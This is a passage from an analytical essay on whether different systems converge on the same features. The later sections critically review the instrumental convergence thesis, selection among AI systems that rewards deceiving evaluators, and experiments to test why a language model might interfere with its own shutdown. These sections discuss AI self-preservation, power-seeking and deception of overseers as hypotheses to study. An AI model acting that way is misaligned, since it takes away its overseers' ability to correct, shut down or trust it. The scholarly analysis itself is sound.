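Shi and colleagues also analyse a case where agreement can't be due to usefulness. A linear autoencoder is a simple network that compresses data and then reconstructs it. It can stretch or mix the numbers in its compressed code in any reversible way, as long as its final stage undoes the change, so many different codes work equally well. Whether two separately trained autoencoders agree on distances depends on which of these codes the training procedure tends to produce. In the terms used earlier, any agreement comes from reachability rather than value.

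### Searches without human examples

The chess program AlphaZero is the clearest case of rediscovery, because it learned by playing against itself and never saw a human game. In 2022, McGrath and colleagues searched its neural network for concepts that human players use. They tested at successive stages of training whether a simple formula could recover each concept from the network's internal activity. Many concepts became easier to recover as AlphaZero learned.

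This is good evidence that strong chess players will tend to find those concepts. It is much weaker evidence about intelligent systems in general, because AlphaZero and humans played by the same rules. The researchers also started from a list of human concepts, so their test could not detect any that AlphaZero had and people lacked. Even when they could recover a concept from the network's activity, AlphaZero did not necessarily use it to choose its moves.

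Digital evolution, in which selection acts on computer programs instead of living things, has also produced designs resembling those in biology. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) collects examples. In Tierra, which Tom Ray built in 1990, parasitic programs evolved that had no copying code of their own and ran their neighbours' code instead. Programs then evolved immunity to the parasites, and others evolved to exploit them. In a different system, simulated soft-bodied creatures evolved opposing muscle groups and stiff, bone-like supports.

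These programs could not have inherited anything from real parasites or animals, but their programmers had supplied some of the necessary parts. Ray's system allowed one program to run another's code, and the soft-bodied creatures could use two kinds of muscle and a stiff material from the start. Lehman and colleagues chose their 32 anecdotes from 90 submissions as a "greatest hits" collection, so we can't use them to estimate how often digital evolution matches biology.

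One of the anecdotes does report the failures. Lenski, who ran the long experiment with *E. coli*, also studied digital organisms with colleagues. The organisms' hardest task was to determine whether two numbers were equal. About half the populations evolved this ability, using from 17 to 43 instructions, so the ability itself looks like a Good Trick, rather than any particular way of doing it.

In another anecdote, the same design was both easier to find and more useful. Researchers evolved robots to find a light, and some spun towards it in loops instead of steering smoothly, as a hand-written program did. Far more of the possible genomes produced spinning than smooth steering, which needed a delicate balance. Spinning also worked better at high motor speeds and was less affected by differences between individual robots.

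### Grid cells, a claim that had to be narrowed

Grid cells once seemed to show that any brain or artificial network that tracks its own position would find the same code for it. A grid cell in a rat's brain fires whenever the rat is at one of many points that form a repeating triangular pattern across the floor. These cells help with path integration, which means tracking one's position from one's own movements. In 2018, Cueva and Wei trained networks to do path integration and reported grid-like units inside them, as did Banino and colleagues.

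Schaeffer, Khona and Fiete, in *No Free Lunch from Deep Learning in Neuroscience* (2022), tested that conclusion by training more than 11,000 networks with different designs and settings. Most learned to track their position in a simulated 2.2-metre-square arena to within 10 centimetres. Few developed grid-like units, even though the researchers concentrated on settings that had worked before and counted any network with at least one such unit as a success.

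Whether grid cells appeared depended on the output the networks were trained to produce. Networks that had to give their position as coordinates did not develop them. Grid cells appeared when the network had to reproduce the activity of artificial "place cells", each most active at one spot and least active in a ring around it. Real place cells also fire at particular spots but lack this ring. In a follow-up paper, *Testing Assumptions Underlying a Unified Theory for the Origin of Grid Cells* (2023), Schaeffer, Khona and colleagues concluded that grid cells in brains probably have a different origin from those in trained networks.

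Dorrell and Whittington (2026) have since reviewed the models in *If Grid Cells are the Answer, What is the Question?* and argued for a narrower claim, that grid cells are a good solution for a system that has to do path integration and encode position accurately under biological limits, such as having few neurons and no negative firing rates. If neurons are plentiful, a simpler code with a cell for each place is better. Whether a feature is useful therefore depends on the network's resources as well as its task.

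Even when the firing patterns match, the cells may do different jobs. Damage to grid cells makes animals worse at path integration. But Dorrell and Whittington describe trained networks in which other units, with striped firing patterns, perform path integration, and these networks can track their position without their grid cells.

Repeating the training also isn't enough to tell whether systems share a feature because it is useful. It can rule out a lucky start, but it can't show that the feature would still appear if the design changed. In *A simple model of co-emergence of grid and place fields* (2026), grid-like units appeared in every network whatever its random starting point, but changing one component of the design reduced their number from 58 to 3.

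### Shared mistakes in language models

Shared mistakes are a better test of how independent language models are than shared right answers, because a shared mistake is more like a shared quirk. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on 14,042 multiple-choice questions, each with three wrong options. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60 per cent of the time, whereas random choices would match 33 per cent of the time. Models from the same company agreed more often, and so did more accurate models, even those from different companies.

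A model from Google and one from the company Writer were both wrong on about 3,100 questions, and they gave the same wrong answer on all but about four. Kim and colleagues knew of no public link between the two models, but a common source or a mix-up in the records is far more likely than independent convergence.

The 60 per cent average is weaker evidence, because some wrong answers are more tempting than others. If one wrong option attracts 75 per cent of mistaken answers and the other two attract 12.5 per cent each, two independent models would match 0.75² + 2 × 0.125² of the time when both are wrong, or about 59 per cent. Errors in the answer key could also raise the figure, since good models would agree on the correct answer and all be marked wrong. That might be one reason more accurate models agree more.

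The same caution applies to a test of Colombian law. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that when models failed a question, they chose the same wrong option 87 per cent of the time. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3 per cent, worse than the best single model's 90.5 per cent. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) allows for tempting options by comparing how often each pair of models agrees with how often other models agree on the same question. This helps identify unusually similar pairs, but it hides anything that all the models have copied from human text.

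Forecasts avoid the problem of multiple-choice options. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), a companion to Spiro's study of architectures, compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.77, whereas earlier research on human forecasters typically found 0.1 to 0.3. The average of n equally good forecasts whose errors have correlation r is as accurate as the average of n/(1 + (n − 1)r) independent ones, so these three models are equivalent to about 1.2 independent forecasters. The comparison with people is rough because a surprising event makes every forecaster wrong in the same direction, and some sets of questions contain more surprises than others.

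According to Spiro, the models also overestimated and underestimated the same kinds of topics that people did before ChatGPT existed. This suggests that the models learned those biases from human text.

Some apparent quirks come from the format of the test. In *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From*, Ali (2026) studied which questions 24 models tended to get right or wrong together. Apart from differences in overall skill, the largest pattern was a preference for certain answer letters, which persisted when Ali reordered the options. This pattern came mainly from one small model. It mostly disappeared when Ali counted an answer as correct only if the model got it right in every arrangement. This result doesn't contradict Kim and colleagues, who measured whether models chose the same wrong option, but tests like theirs need the same check.

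A feature shared by language models may still be useful, but finding it in ten models may be little better evidence of that than finding it in one or two.

### What would count as strong evidence

The strongest evidence would be finding the same feature in networks that have different architectures, learned from different data, and never trained on each other's outputs. Comparing a network trained on text with one trained on raw sensor recordings would be a better test than comparing networks trained on English and Chinese, because people wrote the text in both languages, often about the same things. Companies rarely publish full details of their training data, so researchers may need to train smaller models themselves to rule out copying.

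Researchers should define the feature before looking for it, check whether untrained networks have it too, and report every run. If they found the feature in all of twenty independent runs, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the success rate would be about 83 to 100 per cent. That interval would apply only to the range of designs and data they had sampled.

Researchers who find the same feature in several AI systems still have to show that it is useful. A good test is to block the feature and train the network again from the start. Removing it from a network that is already trained is not enough, because the rest of the network may have come to rely on it. If the retrained network performs just as well, the feature was only one of several good solutions. If performance stays lower across many designs, the feature is probably a Good Trick for that task. If no network can do the task without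 it, it may be a forced move.

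## How to judge the claim that AI systems will converge on the same subgoals

Blocking a feature and retraining the network can show whether one task requires that feature. Instrumental convergence is a much broader claim, because it covers almost any task an AI system might have. Steve Omohundro proposed an early version in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), and the philosopher Nick Bostrom developed it in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012) and the book *Superintelligence* (2014). Both men expected a capable AI system to protect itself, keep its present goals, improve itself and acquire resources, whatever its other goals were.

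The reasoning behind each item is simple. An agent told to fetch coffee can't do it if it no longer exists. An agent that wants to make paperclips will probably make fewer of them if someone changes its goal. Money, energy and computing power help with most projects. Bostrom combined this convergence thesis with the orthogonality thesis, that an intelligent agent could have almost any final goal. If both theses are right, we can predict some of what an AI system will do without knowing its final goal.

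The philosopher John Danaher compared these subgoals to Dennett's Good Tricks in a 2014 essay for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies. Very different agents might arrive at self-preservation, just as very different lineages evolved eyes independently. But Danaher noted that evolution has a single criterion, survival, across many environments, whereas Bostrom's thesis covers many final goals as well as many environments.

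This difference makes the thesis harder to establish. Dennett's "if you want G, do X" now has to hold for most goals G, and the benefits of X have to outweigh its drawbacks for agents with those goals. There is also no equivalent of extinction, which eliminates lineages that lack a vital trick. An agent that neglects a useful subgoal may only do its job less well.

### Useful to have and worth pursuing

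Bostrom's definition contains two claims. The first is that certain things would make an agent more likely to succeed for many goals and in many situations, and the second is that many intelligent agents are therefore likely to pursue them. J. Dmitri Gallow (2024), in *Instrumental Divergence*, objects that the second claim does not follow from the first. Being a billionaire might help Gallow achieve his goals, but he is not at all likely to try to become one, because it would take too much time and might not work. Similarly, an AI system that only wants to deliver a quart of milk as soon as possible has no reason to stockpile resources on the way, since that would delay the delivery.

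David Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, adds that it matters how far agents would go to achieve a subgoal. Most people pursue money, few would rob a bank for it, and hardly anyone tries to take over the world. An argument that AI systems will permanently disempower humanity must show that they would pursue power to that last degree, which takes more than showing that power is useful to them.

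### How often the action with more options is best

Suppose an agent has two possible actions. One leads to outcome A, and the other lets the agent choose later between B, C and D. If all four outcomes are equally likely to be the agent's favourite, the second action is best with probability 3/4, whatever the outcomes are. If A is shutdown, staying on is best for three-quarters of the possible goals.

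In *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power*, Turner, Smith and colleagues (2021) proved general results of this kind for agents that move between a finite number of states and receive a reward in each. They start from any beliefs about the agent's rewards, so they don't have to assume that all goals are equally likely. They then consider every way of reassigning the same rewards to different states. With rewards of 4, 3, 2 and 1 for our four outcomes, there are 24 possible assignments, and in 18 of them the highest reward goes to B, C or D.

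As Thorstad explains, one of their theorems applies when one action leads to a set of possible futures that includes a copy of everything the other action offers, and the agent can't reach either set any other way. In that case, at least as many reassignments favour the action with more options as favour the other. Models of this kind often represent shutdown as a state that leads only to itself, so it offers very few options.

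The figure of 3/4 changes if some goals are more likely than others, and developers train AI systems to make some goals more likely. If training makes A k times as likely to be the favourite as each of the other outcomes, the second action is best with probability 3/(3 + k). That is 1/2 when k is 3, and 1/10 when k is 27. Training can also raise the probability, to 11/12 if it makes B nine times as likely as each of the others.

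The probability that the second action is better also depends on what the agent loses by taking it. Suppose the agent values each outcome at a random number between 0 and 1, and taking the second action loses it c on the same scale. The probability is then 3/4 − c + c⁴/4, which falls from 75 per cent when c is 0 to about 50 per cent when c is 0.25.

An action that leads to more power can be less likely to be the best choice. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) gives an example in which one action leads to a more powerful position than another, scoring 3/4 against 2/3 on a measure of how well an agent could do from there, averaged over possible goals. The first action is optimal with probability only 1/3, because it is a detour for most goals.

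Thorstad doubts that counting reassignments tells us much about a trained agent's behaviour. He values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Someone could have those values reversed, but Thorstad could not easily have ended up that way. Adding blackmail and murder to his options would greatly increase the number of reassignments that favour crime without making him much more likely to commit one. The mistake resembles treating all 13 million equally fit tile shapes as equally likely, when the search strongly favoured the simple ones.

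The count also depends on how we divide up the outcomes. Thorstad imagines replacing the single "off" state with a large network of harmless states in which the agent counts sheep and that it can never leave. If the network is large enough, the theorem favours entering it over doing anything else. Either this is an easy way to make AI systems harmless, or the number of states is a poor guide to what agents will do. The second is more plausible, since a sensible agent would see that the sheep-counting states are much alike.

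These objections weaken the step from the theorems to real systems, though not the theorems themselves. They also depend on training working reasonably well. As evidence that language models understand human values, Thorstad describes a test in which he asked OpenAI's GPT-4o to suppose it was a superintelligent computer whose only aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible. He then asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up the research. The model refused and gave sensible moral reasons. This is good evidence that it can recognise the right answer, but weaker evidence about how it would act, because a model can learn the right answer from human text without having the corresponding goal.

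### What follows from random desires

Gallow grants the assumption that an AI system's desires are a random draw from all possible desires, and still finds much less convergence than Bostrom claimed. In his model, we have no reason to expect one possible world to satisfy the agent better than another, and we can't infer how much it likes one world from how much it likes others. In a one-off choice between two actions, the agent is therefore equally likely to prefer either one, whatever the actions are.

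Gallow finds three biases in more complicated decisions, one of which is towards actions that leave less to chance. If an action could lead to many different worlds, the good and bad ones tend to cancel out, so its expected value is usually close to average and it is rarely the best option. The effect can be small. In his example with three actions, the agent chooses them with probabilities of about 38, 33 and 29 per cent.

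Another bias is towards keeping one's desires. Suppose an agent can either keep its desires and choose between prizes a and b, or adopt new desires that will make it choose a. Two of the three possible results involve keeping its desires, so if all three are equally likely to be its favourite, it keeps them with probability 2/3. But Helena Ward and Jen Semler dispute even this item on Bostrom's list. In *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* (2025), they argue that instrumental rationality does not require an agent to preserve its goals.

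The remaining bias is towards having more choices later. Gallow imagines an agent that can take today's prize, which ends the game, or wait for tomorrow's. If there are ten prizes and each is equally likely to be its favourite, the agent waits on the first day with probability 9/10, by the same arithmetic as in the 3/4 example. So Gallow disagrees with other writers less about whether agents tend to keep their options open than about whether this amounts to seeking power.

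He argues that this bias does not even amount to self-preservation. In one example, an agent can take a safe option, which ends the game, or play Russian roulette, with a 1-in-6 chance of death. If it survives, it faces the same choice again. Only one plan takes the safe option immediately, while many begin with a round of roulette, so an agent with random desires will probably play. The example works because the safe option leaves the agent with nothing further to decide. Ordinarily, staying alive brings more choices than dying does, so the same bias would favour survival.

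Another reply is that Gallow's models omit preparatory actions. Waiting keeps the later prizes available but doesn't make any of them easier to get, whereas money or computing power might help an agent get whatever it wanted. Preparation has drawbacks, as the milk example shows, so this reply does not establish the whole thesis. But even odds in a one-off choice are a poor guide to actions whose main purpose is to help with later actions.

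### Tarsney's analysis of power

Christian Tarsney's *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) gives a model that covers such actions. It describes each position an agent could be in by the lotteries the agent can choose from there. A lottery is a list of outcomes with a probability for each. A more powerful position offers a wider range of lotteries. Extra money, for example, might raise the agent's chance of getting any outcome it aimed for.

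Tarsney then considers an agent with randomly generated goals. He assumes that we have no reason to expect it to prefer one outcome to another, that it could have any pattern of preferences, and that it is not indifferent to everything. How reliably the agent chooses the more powerful position depends on what "wider" means.

| How position X compares with position Y | How often the agent chooses X |
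|---|---|
| X offers everything Y does, and more | More than half the time |
| X extends Y's range in every direction | With probability 1 |
| X offers everything Y does, and more, once we relabel the outcomes | At least half the time |
| X extends Y's range in every direction, once we relabel the outcomes | More than half the time |

Relabelling lets us compare positions that offer different things, such as a choice between three holidays and a choice between two cars. The strongest result, in the second row, doesn't allow relabelling. Tarsney acknowledges that it also rarely applies exactly, because most real choices close off some possibilities while opening others.

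His treatment of survival is more favourable to Bostrom than Gallow's is. A dead agent cannot influence anything, so it has only one lottery, or set of probabilities over outcomes. If a living agent could get the same lottery by doing nothing, it would have that option and others as well.

The two philosophers differ partly because they count outcomes differently. In Tarsney's model, which suits an agent that cares only about results, an outcome is the same however the agent reached it. Gallow prefers a model in which the agent may also care about what it did to get there. Two different actions then never lead to exactly the same outcome, so neither can offer everything that the other does. Tarsney accepts that a strong enough aversion to power-seeking could override any advantage, but adds that if we know nothing about an agent, we have no more reason to expect an aversion to power than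 an attraction to it.

He also proves that no complete ranking of positions by power can predict what agents with random goals will prefer. Suppose there are four outcomes. In the first position, the agent can rule out any one of them, leaving the other three equally likely. In the second, it can raise the probability of any one outcome to 1/2, leaving the rest at 1/6 each. An agent that values three outcomes at 1 and the fourth at 0 can expect 1 from the first position and 5/6 from the second. An agent that values only one outcome can expect 1/3 from the first and 1/2 from the second. To predict which position agents will choose, we need to know whether most of them value many of the outcomes or only a few.

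The thesis becomes more informative if an agent has a good chance of getting nearly absolute power, the ability to bring about almost any outcome with near certainty. Tarsney argues that this would tempt most agents, unless they expected to do very well without it or would have to give up a great deal to try for it. The thesis is much less predictive where many strong agents compete, as in the human world today.

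An agent can also gain power without taking it from anyone. If everyone in a group of friends would accept any pizza toppings the others suggest, each of them has complete power over the toppings. But if they want different toppings and refuse to give way, one person's power limits another's. To argue that AI systems will disempower people, one therefore has to show both that the systems tend to seek power and that their goals conflict with people's.

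### Selection without planning

All these models describe an agent that chooses a subgoal because it helps with a final goal. AI systems could also come to behave the same way without planning, because people keep and copy the systems that do. For example, a chatbot that users become attached to may stay in service longer than its rivals, even if it has no preference about whether it survives. The comparison with Good Tricks is closer here because the search again has a single criterion, which is whether people keep and copy the system. We then have to show only that the behaviour helps a system spread, rather than that it helps with most final goals.

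The AI researcher Dan Hendrycks warned in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023) that selection among AI systems could favour traits harmful to people. Kenneth Harris models one version of this concern in *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (2026). In his model, AI systems design their successors, and the computing power that people choose to give each system's descendants determines that system's fitness.

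Fitness doesn't have to rise in this model, because a system can design successors that are very different from itself and worse. Harris proves that average fitness will approach the highest reachable level if fitness has an upper limit and every system has at least some fixed chance of producing a copy of itself that will only ever make exact copies. Good designs then can't disappear merely because their successors are bad.

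He next supposes that a system's fitness is f = f_C + f_D, where f_C comes from real capability and f_D from deceiving the people who evaluate it. If capability can contribute up to 10 units and deception up to 3, the population approaches a fitness of 13, which requires the maximum of both. Selection therefore favours deception as well as capability.

The result depends on deception bringing a net benefit. If evaluators caught it often enough and gave deceptive systems fewer resources, f_D would be highest for honest systems and, by the same theorem, selection would favour honesty. Harris also assumes that deceptive systems are no better or worse than others at designing capable successors, and he leaves out communication between systems. He suggests allocating resources by objective criteria, such as performance on a well-defined computing task. Systems might still exploit flaws in the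 criteria, but they would no longer gain resources by misleading a human judge.

### Telling the explanations apart in tests

Suppose researchers give a language model a list of tasks and it interferes with a program that is about to shut it down. It may be protecting itself so that it can finish the tasks. Or the instructions may have been ambiguous, and the model treated finishing the tasks as more important than allowing the shutdown. It may also be imitating human stories about machines that resist being shut down, or repeating a habit that training happened to reward.

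Changing the test can help separate these explanations. If ambiguity was the cause, the model should stop interfering with shutdown once the instructions clearly state that shutdown takes priority. This result wouldn't be conclusive, though, because the new instruction may also change the model's goal. Varying whether shutdown would hinder the task tests instrumental convergence more directly. A model that protects itself only as a subgoal should resist when work remains, but not when it has finished or when another system will complete the work equally well. If it resists just as often in all cases, self-preservation may be a final goal or a habit. If its behaviour depends mainly on whether the prompt reads like science fiction, imitation is more likely.

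Researchers can test resource-seeking in a similar way, by varying how much the extra resources help and what the model must give up to get them. If a model collects resources it can't use, its behavior is not evidence that collecting them is a useful subgoal.

If a thousand copies of one model all resist shutdown, they count as a single origin of that tendency, because they all got it from the same training. The thousand runs show how reliably that model resists. Models from several companies would be better evidence of convergence, though they share much of their training text.

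The thesis is about agents with different final goals, so a good experiment would train many agents from scratch, without human text, and give them a wide range of goals. Researchers could then measure how many pursued the same subgoal as doing so took more effort. The result would depend on which goals and environments they chose.
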